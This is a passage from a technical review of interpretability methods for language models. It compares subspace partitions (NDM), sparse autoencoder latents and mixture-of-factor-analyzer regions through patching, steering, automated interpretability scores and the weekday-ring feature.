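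The case for dividing by variance is weaker, because doing so can hide a real effect. In test 3, swapping one of NDM's 32-dimensional subspaces lowers the logit difference by 2.31, and the next largest effect is 0.78, yet the score per unit of variance is only 0.38. The subspace probably has a large variance, because its activations nearly all point the same way but differ greatly in length, with very large values at the end-of-text token.

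NDM's best result is on test 1, where swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowers the logit difference by 3.60 and no other subspace has an effect above 0.03. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports an average logit difference of about 3.3 on a different set of sentences of the same kind. Swapping this one subspace may therefore be enough to cancel the model's preference for the correct name.

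### Checking the gap

The two partitions have different numbers of subspaces, so their highest possible Gini coefficients also differ. With S subspaces, the maximum is (S − 1)/S, reached when a single subspace has all the effect. This is 0.86 for seven subspaces and 0.92 for thirteen. Dividing every score by its maximum raises NDM's overall average to 0.78 and the SAE partition's to 0.65, which narrows the gap only from 0.15 to 0.13. On the plain score, however, the SAE partition moves slightly ahead, with 0.78 against 0.75.

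Another SAE partition has about as many subspaces as NDM at each of the four layers (9, 12, 12 and 11, compared with 11, 11, 12 and 13), and it also averages 0.56. A difference in the number of subspaces therefore cannot account for NDM's lead.

Huang and Hahn tuned both NDM and the SAE partition on these five tests, so both figures are probably somewhat too high. But 22 of the 24 combinations of NDM settings they tried scored above the SAE method's best result, so NDM's lead did not depend on a lucky choice. The 13 SAE partitions they report scored between 0.31 and 0.56.

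The choice of text is a more serious problem. All 24 combinations used a partition learned from MiniPile. With OpenWebText, the six settings that Huang and Hahn tried scored between 0.54 and 0.61, two of them below 0.56. Scores fell on tests 2 to 5 but held up on test 1. If NDM had learned only from OpenWebText, its advantage over the SAE partition would have looked marginal.

The SAE baseline could probably be better, too. Huang and Hahn tried two clustering algorithms, but one produced a few huge groups and many tiny ones. None of its partitions met their size limits, so all the reported partitions come from spectral clustering of cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is a questionable way to tell whether latents belong to the same variable. Latents for opposite points on a circle, for instance, have a cosine of −1 even though they represent values of the same variable. Grouping latents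 by how they fire together, as Bhalla and colleagues did on synthetic shapes, might work better, but this suite has no such baseline.

The construction also stops the SAE from using non-orthogonal directions, which is one of its main freedoms. Groups early in the order keep all their directions, and later groups lose whatever overlaps with earlier ones. The result is good evidence that NDM finds better partitions than this way of converting an SAE does, but much weaker evidence that the SAE lacks the information needed for the same interventions.

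### Editing with the latents themselves

Makelov and colleagues use the sentences about Mary and John to test SAE latents without turning them into a partition. They first build a supervised dictionary. For a sentence p, this approximates an activation as

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}(p)}.$$

Here ā is the average activation, and the three vectors stand for the correct name, the repeated name and the order of the names. For example, the vector for "Mary" as the correct name is the average activation over sentences where "Mary" is correct, minus ā. To change the name in the model's internal state, one subtracts this vector and adds the one for another name.

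One can therefore judge an SAE by replacing the few latents that contribute most to a name and checking whether the output changes as it does with the supervised vectors. The latents do not have to match those vectors one for one, so an SAE can pass even if it divides the task differently.

Makelov and colleagues found that some SAEs edit this information about as well as the supervised dictionary. These SAEs had newer designs and were trained on activations from the task's own sentences, which is a large advantage over training on general text. Makelov and colleagues edited the outputs of groups of attention heads, while Huang and Hahn worked on the residual stream, so the SAE results can't be used to rank SAE latents against NDM. They do show that swapping SAE latents can work when an experiment allows several to change together.

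### Remembered facts and facts in the context

Larger models lack such detailed circuits, so Huang and Hahn use prompts in which two sources of information conflict. One prompt includes the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later has the model complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt.

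The experiment uses two altered versions of each prompt. In one, an invented person replaces Planck in both places, so the model has no fact to recall but can still copy from the prompt. In the other, the invented person replaces him only in the first sentence, so the model can still use what it recalls about Planck, but the prompt no longer links him to the false claim. The experiment covers 552 prize winners for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B, all people whose field the model can correctly recall. Each invented name has as many tokens as the real one, so that the positions match. Each swap replaces one subspace at every token of the prompt.

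Without any intervention, Qwen copies the false claim about 60% of the time. Swapping in a 256-dimensional subspace from prompts with no real person raises this to 100%. Swapping in the same subspace from prompts with a broken link does not make the model give the remembered answer more often. This subspace seems to matter for memory and not for copying. A 64-dimensional subspace shows the opposite pattern. Gemma also has subspaces with a strong effect in one condition and a negligible effect in the other.

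For a random rotation, the unrotated coordinates and both orders of PCA, the two effects tend to rise and fall together. This holds for the unrotated coordinates in Qwen even though Huang and Hahn found that many blocks of them are already fairly independent, so low estimated dependence between blocks is apparently not enough to separate the two routes.

These experiments show that NDM can find useful subspaces in models larger than GPT-2 Small, but they do not show that it does so better than an SAE, because they have no SAE baseline. Huang and Hahn also chose the layer after preliminary patching, and kept the best of eight combinations of settings for Qwen and ten for Gemma. The effects do not establish what a subspace encodes. The subspace that matters for copying could encode the false fact itself, or only a signal that the name has occurred before.

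### Dormant pathways

All these results rely on subspace patching, so they are open to the objection about dormant pathways that Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised in 2023. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability and has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the altered one is (−1, 0).

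Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 replaces the clean activation's component (0.5, 0.5) with (−0.5, −0.5), so the activation becomes (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never has on real text, and the output changes.

Huang and Hahn reply that NDM avoids such dependent subspaces. This fits the example, where the components along the two diagonals share 1 bit of information and the original coordinates share none. Makelov and colleagues themselves recommended patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where these experiments take place. Huang and Hahn also inspected the important subspaces to see whether their contents fit the tests.

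However, NDM does not guarantee that its subspaces are independent, because it merges two of them only if their estimated mutual information is above 0.04 nats per dimension. Two 64-dimensional subspaces could therefore share about 5.1 nats, or 7 bits, and remain separate, which is far more than the single bit in the example. Shared information alone does not create a dormant pathway, so the GPT-2 results are not necessarily illusory, but the threshold cannot rule out such a pathway.

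The reply also applies only to NDM. Huang and Hahn did not build the SAE subspaces to be independent, so swapping one may produce combinations that never occur in real text. In the example, patching along either diagonal changes the output, which would spread a spurious effect over two subspaces and lower the Gini coefficient. Some of NDM's advantage could therefore come from producing fewer unnatural activations. That would help anyone who wants to intervene on a model, but it would be weaker evidence of where the model stores the information.

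### A common task for latents and subspaces

To compare methods more broadly, researchers need a causal variable that every method tries to change. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. For example, an intervention might use the activation for Tokyo to change the country of Paris to Japan, while the model still associates Paris with the French language.

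The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes three of these attributes and a multiple-choice task in which the variable is the position of the correct answer in the list. For PCA and SAEs, a supervised step learns a mask that selects which directions to swap. The mask can select a whole set of latents, which removes the main difficulty with patching single ones. The benchmark also applies the mask to the model's own coordinates. Distributed alignment search instead uses the labels to learn the subspace itself.

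Shafran and colleagues added MFA to this comparison, with the same kind of mask over its centres and loadings. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each method's best layer:

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Own coordinates | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
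| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

SAE latents do surprisingly badly, scoring below the model's own coordinates in six of the eight rows. They average 62.8, slightly below PCA (64.5) and further below the model's own coordinates (68.9), MFA (71.5) and distributed alignment search (77.5). The mask allows several latents to be changed together, so the SAEs' poor result is hard to attribute to a restriction to one latent at a time.

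MFA's lead over the SAEs is less convincing than it appears from the scores. Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own training data instead of using their large ones. They used 25 or 50 regions for the facts and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice task, and reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs were large public dictionaries trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues found their most effective latents in SAEs trained on the task, so a fair comparison should also include SAEs trained on the benchmark's data. MFA also used a modified mask that first selects a region and then the coordinates inside it.

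In Llama, MFA's score for continent stays at 81% or 82% from the fifteenth layer to the last. The SAE's score falls from a peak of 70.6% to 62.6% at the last layer, and the score for the model's own coordinates falls from 78.1% to 64.7%. Shafran and colleagues do not explain why MFA avoids this decline, so it is unclear whether local geometry accounts for the whole difference.

Two further experiments help show which parts of MFA matter. In the first, the mask can use only the regions' centres. Gemma's scores for facts are almost unchanged, at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, but accuracy for the answer's position falls from 80% to 39%, so this variable needs the subspaces inside the regions. In the second, a single factor analyzer of the same rank replaces the mixture. The single analyzer matches the mixture on the facts but reaches only about 35% on the answer's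 position in both models.

For facts about places, either many centres or one shared subspace is enough, so the multi-region structure cannot explain MFA's advantage on these facts. The answer's position is better evidence for local subspaces because neither simplification works there, although MFA still scores lower than the model's own coordinates.

This comparison does not include NDM, which would be poorly suited to RAVEL's original task. A city's country determines its continent, so the two attributes have high mutual information. Huang and Hahn therefore took their Nobel Prize winners from RAVEL but avoided its usual task. They doubt that a model would store such attributes in separate subspaces, and expect that NDM might merge them even if it did. The success of distributed alignment search suggests that interventions can at least partly separate dependent attributes. A partition that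 correctly identifies independent subspaces could therefore still be too coarse for a researcher who wants to change a city's country without changing its language.

### Steering with regions and latents

Steering means changing activations so that the model writes about a chosen concept. An SAE latent steers by adding a multiple of its direction, while an MFA region moves the activation part of the way towards its centre:

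$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu_k.$$

Shafran and colleagues compared SAE latents with regions at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, using 250 randomly chosen latents or regions in each setting. The SAEs were public and had about 65,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. Each model wrote eight continuations of "I think that" at each of 15 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the concept. The final score for each latent or region is the harmonic mean of these two scores at its best steering strength, which is low if either score is low.

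On Gemma, MFA roughly doubled the SAEs' median score. On Llama it raised the median by about a third, although layer 8 was an exception. In most settings, MFA also beat difference-in-means, a simple supervised method that steers along the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. An ordinary instruction in the prompt and a direction trained with labels both beat all the unsupervised methods. Larger mixtures did not consistently steer better than small ones.

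The mixtures gained by matching the concept more strongly, but their fluency was slightly worse. At the later Gemma layer, it averaged between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 1.00 for the SAE. The concept score also depends on how accurately each unit is described. Shafran and colleagues took the descriptions of SAE latents from Neuronpedia, a public database, but had a newer language model describe the mixtures' regions. An SAE latent with a poor description could therefore get a low score even if it steered the model reliably.

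The form of the intervention matters too. In a preliminary comparison on 100 other units from the later Gemma layer, the mean scores were:

| Units | Adding a vector | Moving towards a vector |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| MFA centres | 0.124 | 0.24 |

SAE latents did better when both methods added a vector to the activation, and MFA did better when both moved the activation towards a vector. Shafran and colleagues reasonably used the better operation for each method in the main experiment, since an MFA centre is a location and an SAE latent is a direction. Even so, the best means differ by only about 23%, and scores vary widely within each method, with standard deviations around 0.2. The doubled median in the main experiment is a larger advantage, but it does not mean that a typical region steers reliably.

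These scores are limited as a comparison with subspaces mainly because they use only the centres. Each centre is a single vector, so the experiment shows that locations can be useful for steering but does not test the multi-dimensional subspaces around them. Shafran and colleagues also give examples of steering with the loadings. In a Gemma region for the word "developing", one loading promotes words such as "countries" and "nations", and another promotes "symptoms" and "leukemia". These loadings plausibly distinguish uses of the word, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often the loadings work.

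## What people and automated raters find in the units

Patching can show that a subspace matters for one task, but not what it encodes in ordinary text. Huang and Hahn therefore interpreted their GPT-2 subspaces by hand, looking for inputs that give nearly the same activation in a subspace. For SAE latents, researchers usually have a language model write a label for each latent, then test how well the label predicts when the latent is active. Both methods produce convincing interpretations, but at least for SAE latents, some random controls also produce them.

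### Reading a subspace through its preimages

If several inputs give the same activation in a subspace, later layers cannot use that subspace to tell them apart. The only information available there is what the inputs have in common. Huang, Hahn and two colleagues built a method called InversionView on this idea in 2024, training a network to generate inputs that give the same activation. For the GPT-2 subspaces, Huang and Hahn instead search for such inputs in a fixed collection of text.

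The collection contains 2,000 random sequences from MiniPile and 1,000 prompts from each of the two tasks in the patching tests. Running GPT-2 Small on this text gives about 1.18 million activations at each of four layers. Each subspace has its own database, which stores the activations' components in that subspace and links them to the text. To read a subspace at a token, one retrieves all stored components whose cosine similarity to the token's component is above 0.85, which means they are within about 32 degrees of it.

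One of their examples is the token "a" in a passage about releasing copyrighted work "under a different licence". They examine its activation after the fifth layer in four subspaces. In the first, the retrieved inputs all have "a" as the current token. In the second, the current tokens differ but immediately follow "under". In the third, the tokens come from unrelated texts but are all near the 118th position, and in the fourth, the retrieved texts are about licences and permission. The same activation therefore encodes the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic, each in a different subspace.

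These interpretations also hold for other tokens. In the previous-token subspace, searching from "different" finds tokens that follow "a", and searching from "licence" finds tokens that follow "different". In the position subspace, searching from tokens near positions 384 and 565 finds others near the same positions, and raising the threshold to 0.99 makes the positions match more closely.

This method would work poorly on whole activations. A match would need the same token at the same position in a text on the same topic, and a collection of this size contains few such pairs. Components with large values would also dominate the cosine similarity and hide what the smaller ones encode.

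Huang and Hahn sometimes lower the threshold from 0.85. At "licence", they lower it to 0.75 because the current-token subspace has too few matches. At "under", they lower it to 0.7 for the previous-token subspace, and find "work" just before the token in some texts and "copyright" in others. They conclude that the subspace encodes both words here. This is plausible, but a reader who can adjust the threshold is more likely to find a pattern.

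### A catalogue of two layers

Huang and Hahn tried to interpret every subspace after the fifth and tenth layers, and found a reading for 9 of 11 and 9 of 13, respectively:

| Reading | Fifth layer: subspaces (dimensions) | Tenth layer: subspaces (dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | 5 (512) | 5 (416) |
| Previous token | 1 (64) | none |
| Repetition in the context | 1 (64) | none |
| Induction output | none | 1 (64) |
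| Topic or main object | 1 (32) | 1 (64) |
| Position | 1 (32) | 1 (32) |
| Syntactic role | none | 1 (64) |
| No clear reading | 2 (64) | 4 (128) |

(Their list gives the syntactic subspace 32 dimensions, but their table of patching effects gives 64, which is the only figure that makes the total 768.)

Induction is a form of copying. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is "A", certain attention heads retrieve "B" as a likely continuation. The induction subspace after the tenth layer had the largest effect in the patching test on years. In ordinary text it also holds retrieved words and word fragments such as "ant", so holding years is one use of a more general variable.

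The label "local context" is much less specific. The five subspaces with this label make up two thirds of the dimensions after the fifth layer. They usually encode only the last one or two tokens, in slightly different ways. At the name "John", for example, one subspace encodes roughly "a first name, with another name nearby", while another encodes exactly "John". After the tenth layer, they tend to cover longer stretches of text, such as a clause.

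Some subspaces also encode different things depending on the input. In the phrase "for a while", one subspace encodes only the current token at "for" and "a", but the whole phrase at "while", as if the model had merged it into a single unit. The repetition subspace groups different tokens together if they are fairly uncommon and have occurred before. Otherwise it encodes the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may use this subspace for a default value when there is no repetition, or that NDM may have failed to separate two variables.

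The cosine search fails on one of the unread subspaces after the fifth layer, because its activations differ mainly in length, much like those of the subspace with the largest effect in the third patching test. An unreadable subspace can therefore still matter to the model. (The unread subspaces after the tenth layer also hold much more of the variance than their size suggests.)

In the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and Hahn interpreted two subspaces that affect the recall of facts. One encodes "first name" at the start of a person's name and "economist" once there are enough tokens to identify an economist. The other carries the field of the most recently recognised person to later tokens, including ordinary words such as "Prize". They sometimes found no clear interpretation for individual preimages in the second subspace.

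### What the catalogue lacks

Huang and Hahn interpreted the subspaces themselves. They publish example preimages and an online tool for checking others, but they report no ratings by people who did not know the hypothesis, no automated scores and no share of preimages that passed a fixed test. Their judgment, "interpretable most of the time", is therefore an informed impression. For the induction subspace after the seventh layer, they say they deliberately chose examples in which induction was active, because in many other cases the subspace mostly encodes the current token.

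Huang and Hahn also report no readings of a random partition. Simple geometry suggests that all its blocks would give similar preimages, much like those of the whole activation. The cosine similarity between two activations in a random 64-dimensional subspace is close to its value in the full space, typically differing by only about 0.035 if the full value is 0.85. They expect whole-activation preimages to share mostly recent tokens, so a reader might well label every random block "local context".

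The five local-context subspaces are therefore weak evidence that NDM has found natural units. The contrast between position, topic and previous token is much better evidence, because it could not appear if all the blocks gave similar preimages.

### Automated scores for SAE latents

SAEs have too many latents to label by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe when a neuron was active and another predict the neuron's activation values from this description. They scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual values. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used automated interpretation to compare SAE latents with directions from PCA and independent component analysis, and the comparison favoured the SAEs. This result helped to make SAEs popular,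 but all three methods produce single directions, so it is not evidence about subspaces.

Predicting activation values takes a lot of compute, so Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests in 2024 that take less. In detection, the rater gets a latent's label and several passages, and must identify the passages in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the rater must decide whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

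Korznikov and colleagues ran a test similar to detection on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents. They sampled 200 latents per SAE and gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated each latent most strongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of the latent, and a separate run used the description to classify 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that did not. Latents from a fully trained BatchTopK SAE had an average accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

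That is a high score, but the test is easier than ordinary use because the latent is active in half the passages. Suppose a latent is active in 1% of passages and the rater is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the latent is active. Of every 1,000 passages, the rater would flag 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so only one in twelve of its flags would be right.

### Random models and random dictionaries

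Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score requires a trained language model. They used open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on several randomised versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and a third used the model's own weights from before training. They used Llama-3.1-70B to label 100 latents from each SAE and to do the fuzzing test.

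In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a negative control, which fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent embedding.

A random network preserves some information about its input. If an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sparse sum, with different directions. The token "licence" therefore still has a recognisable trace several layers into a random model, and "active on the word licence" is an accurate label for a latent that detects it. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue the SAE gives a correct interpretation of a very simple computation.

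The trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth, so their latents were mostly specific to one or a few tokens. Fuzzing scores don't reflect this difference because a label for a single word can be just as accurate as a label for an abstract idea.

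Other results are more favourable to the scores. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and closely tied to a word. They leave open whether SAEs learn more from trained models, but argue that average scores are not evidence that they do.

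Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The latents in this version had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They conclude that high interpretability scores do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

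The result is less damaging than it looks from these two numbers. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. More importantly, the test concerns only when latents are active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. A version with a frozen random encoder is a better control, and its latents did much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7. Some still had sensible labels, presumably because a few of the tens of thousands of random directions happen to match a topic or a type of word. The single latent that best predicted a given concept was also nearly as accurate with random decoder directions as with learned ones.

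### Would subspace readings pass the same control?

Huang and Hahn did not report a random-model test of this kind for the readings of GPT-2's subspaces, but one can work out which readings would be most likely to fail it. "Current token" needs no learning beyond the embeddings, which remain part of the residual stream at every layer. GPT-2 also adds a position embedding at the start, so a position subspace might survive if one kept both sets of trained embeddings and randomised the other weights. A topic subspace might survive too, because a random attention head with small weights spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and an average of those tokens is a crude summary of the topic.

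"Previous token" and "induction output", by contrast, require attention heads that look one token back or find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and a random model is very unlikely to contain such heads. They are also among the readings best supported by patching. I expect NDM would find much less in a model whose embeddings are also random, because token and position would be spread over the same 768 dimensions instead of being separated into orthogonal subspaces.

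A fair test would need a new score, because a subspace has no "active" or "inactive" state to predict. Researchers could give a rater a subspace's label, such as "previous token", and three inputs, then ask which of the first two is closer to the third in that subspace. They could run this test on NDM, a random rotation and PCA blocks, in trained and random models. The label "local context" would probably score well almost everywhere, but "previous token" should do so only where a model has learned to store that token.

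### Regions and offsets

MFA has had a direct comparison with SAEs. Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and split each activation into the parts that the method adds together. For MFA these are the centre of a region and the offset from it, and for an SAE they are the contributions of all active latents. If the parts are $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and I is the set that raters judged interpretable, the score for the activation is

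$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

MFA averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. About three quarters of the SAE latents active in a text had no interpretable connection to it.

The gap is very large, but the two methods faced different tests. Graduate students judged the MFA offsets by comparing an activation's nearest neighbours within its region with the points furthest from it. They looked for a concept that was strong among the neighbours and weak or absent among the distant points. This is a fairly easy test, since even a poor set of coordinates may keep similar uses of a word closer together than very different ones. For SAE latents, a language model judged whether an existing description from Neuronpedia fitted the text. The model agreed substantially with students on 100 cases (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the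 SAE result depends on the quality of the descriptions, as it did in the steering test.

The formula also favours a method with a few large parts. If a region's centre has length 10 and the offset has length 5, an interpretable centre alone gives a score of 0.67. An SAE spreads the same activation over dozens of latents, many of them weakly active. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from each latent's strongest activations, so they may fit weak ones badly. That could also explain why SAE latents average 0.90 in one evaluation and 0.29 in another. The scores measure different things, and the lower one better reflects what someone finds when trying to explain a single activation.

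Shafran and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort a sample of regions and loadings, after checking its labels against those of graduate students. Narrow regions centre on a particular word or pattern, and broad ones on a theme such as films. The students and the model could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. In Gemma-2-2B, increasing the number of regions mostly produced narrower ones, while in Llama-3.1-8B most stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

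MFA also divides concepts among its units. For each of 670 regions, GPT-5-mini judged whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Emotions, for instance, span several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. A reader has to combine these regions to get the whole concept, just as one has to combine SAE latents to get a whole variable. The distances between centres make the neighbouring regions easy to find.

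### How much work one reading saves

Huang and Hahn argue that subspaces need much less interpretation than latents, because a few preimages are enough to show what kind of information a subspace holds. For a layer of GPT-2 Small, that means interpreting 11 subspaces instead of labeling 24,576 latents. This does reduce the work for the previous-token subspace, where a few examples plausibly cover every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that have no latent of their own.

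Subspaces have less of an advantage for someone who wants to explain one activation. The 60 or so active latents have labels once the automated pipeline has run. The 11 subspaces have only general labels, and finding out which previous token or topic the activation encodes takes a new search in each subspace. A researcher also learns very little from knowing that an attention head reads from a subspace for "local context", whereas a latent for a particular word or phrase might suggest what information the head uses.

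Labeling a subspace from a few examples can also mislead. Someone who read the repetition subspace only at common words would label it "current token" and miss its more interesting use. Latents have the same problem when a label describes only their strongest activations. But a wrong label for a 64-dimensional subspace affects every token, while one mislabeled latent is a tiny part of the dictionary.

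Huang and Hahn mention that training a small SAE inside each subspace, with only one latent active at a time, could give both levels of detail. They expect its latents to be the centres of clusters, such as one for each common previous token, so reading a latent would be roughly like reading a preimage. The subspace would have one general label and each latent a specific one. An automated rater could test the specific labels in the usual way, and the general label would describe what they should have in common.

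## Subspaces found in sparse dictionaries and built into them

One could partition the residual stream into subspaces and then train a small SAE inside each, but researchers have more often started with sparse dictionaries. Some look for groups of latents in a trained SAE that span a meaningful subspace, and others build dictionaries whose units are subspaces. If latents are the values of larger variables, as Huang and Hahn suppose, either approach might recover those variables.

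### Circles for days, months and years

The best-known subspace of this kind is a plane in which the days of the week form a ring. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it by clustering SAE latents (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They grouped latents by cosine similarity because they expected a sparsity penalty to spread many latents around such a ring, where neighbouring latents have high cosine similarity.

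For GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues divided the roughly 25,000 latents of a public SAE at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They reconstructed activations from each cluster's latents alone, left out tokens where none of those latents fired, and plotted the results with PCA. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century formed rings in calendar order. The rings appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the ring's radius varies with it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

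A ring in a plot doesn't show that the plane is a single unit. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place are independent parts. The breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed, splits into parts that never occur together. Two scores measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points f comes to splitting in each way:

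$$S(f)=\min_{R} I(a;b), \qquad M_{\epsilon}(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\ \Pr\!\left(\lvert v\cdot f+c\rvert<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\right).$$

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates a and b over all rotations R. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow straight band, where v and c set the band's direction and position and ε (0.1 in the tests) sets its width. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

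The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by S(1 − M). Combining the two scores another way put months 105th, so the test can narrow a search but would not have singled out these clusters. Engels and colleagues also inspected about 500 clusters by eye and do not know why they found so few interpretable ones. Their clustering may be too weak, multi-dimensional features may be rare, or most of these features may need more than two dimensions.

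Engels and colleagues' definition fits NDM less well than Huang and Hahn suggest when they equate their feature groups with these multi-dimensional features. A variable such as "previous token" does have parts that depend on each other, but each token has its own direction and only one token applies at a time, as with the breed of a dog. The variable is therefore reducible under the definition.

GPT-2 has the rings but correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", so Engels and colleagues ran their causal tests on Mistral 7B (31 correct) and Llama 3 8B (29 correct). They replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

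For most of these tests, they found the circle using day labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, they also tried the plane from the SAE clusters, using labels only to place the days within it. They measured success by subtracting the intended answer's logit from the original answer's, so lower is better. The average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a circle found from labels. When they applied the layer 8 circles to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the label-based circle scored 0.03. A group of latents can therefore span a subspace that the model uses, at least for weekdays in Mistral.

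### A ring or seven spokes

The weekday ring has become the standard example of a curved feature, but it may consist of only seven separate states. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it is continuous. At layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested continuity in three models, with their main results from Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days at layer 2 and moved the activation along it in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects the residual stream at layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest along seven spokes, one through each day.

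The gaps do not seem to represent the time of day either. In sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but steering along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Activations clustered around the seven spokes in natural text too.

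Bhalla and colleagues report smooth changes in Llama's output when they steer between days at layer 19. The choice of layer may explain why their result differs from that of Gupta and colleagues, who also saw smoother changes when they steered at layer 28, closer to the output. Low sensitivity is only an indirect sign that a model normally uses a region, but the natural-text result doesn't depend on it.

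If the days lie on seven spokes, a line along the Monday spoke contains every Monday and no other day. Monday would count as a one-dimensional feature that never occurs together with the others, so the weekday plane would be reducible after all. The plane would still be useful as a unit, because the angle between two spokes shows how many days apart they are, and the interventions on Mistral worked by changing that angle. The SAE's latents would correspond to the variable's values, and the plane to the variable itself. This is much closer to Huang and Hahn's account than a continuous ring is.

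### How SAEs divide a curved concept

At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues looked for compact capture, in which a small fixed group of latents acts as coordinates for a whole curved concept. They trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions and a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, such as age, temperature or colour, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance.

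Explained variance kept rising as latents were added, well past the concept's dimension, before it levelled off. An SAE that captured a three-dimensional concept compactly would need only about three latents to account for nearly all of it. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs dilute the concepts over many partly redundant latents. The explained variance is averaged over concepts and SAE designs, so some concepts may be captured more compactly than others.

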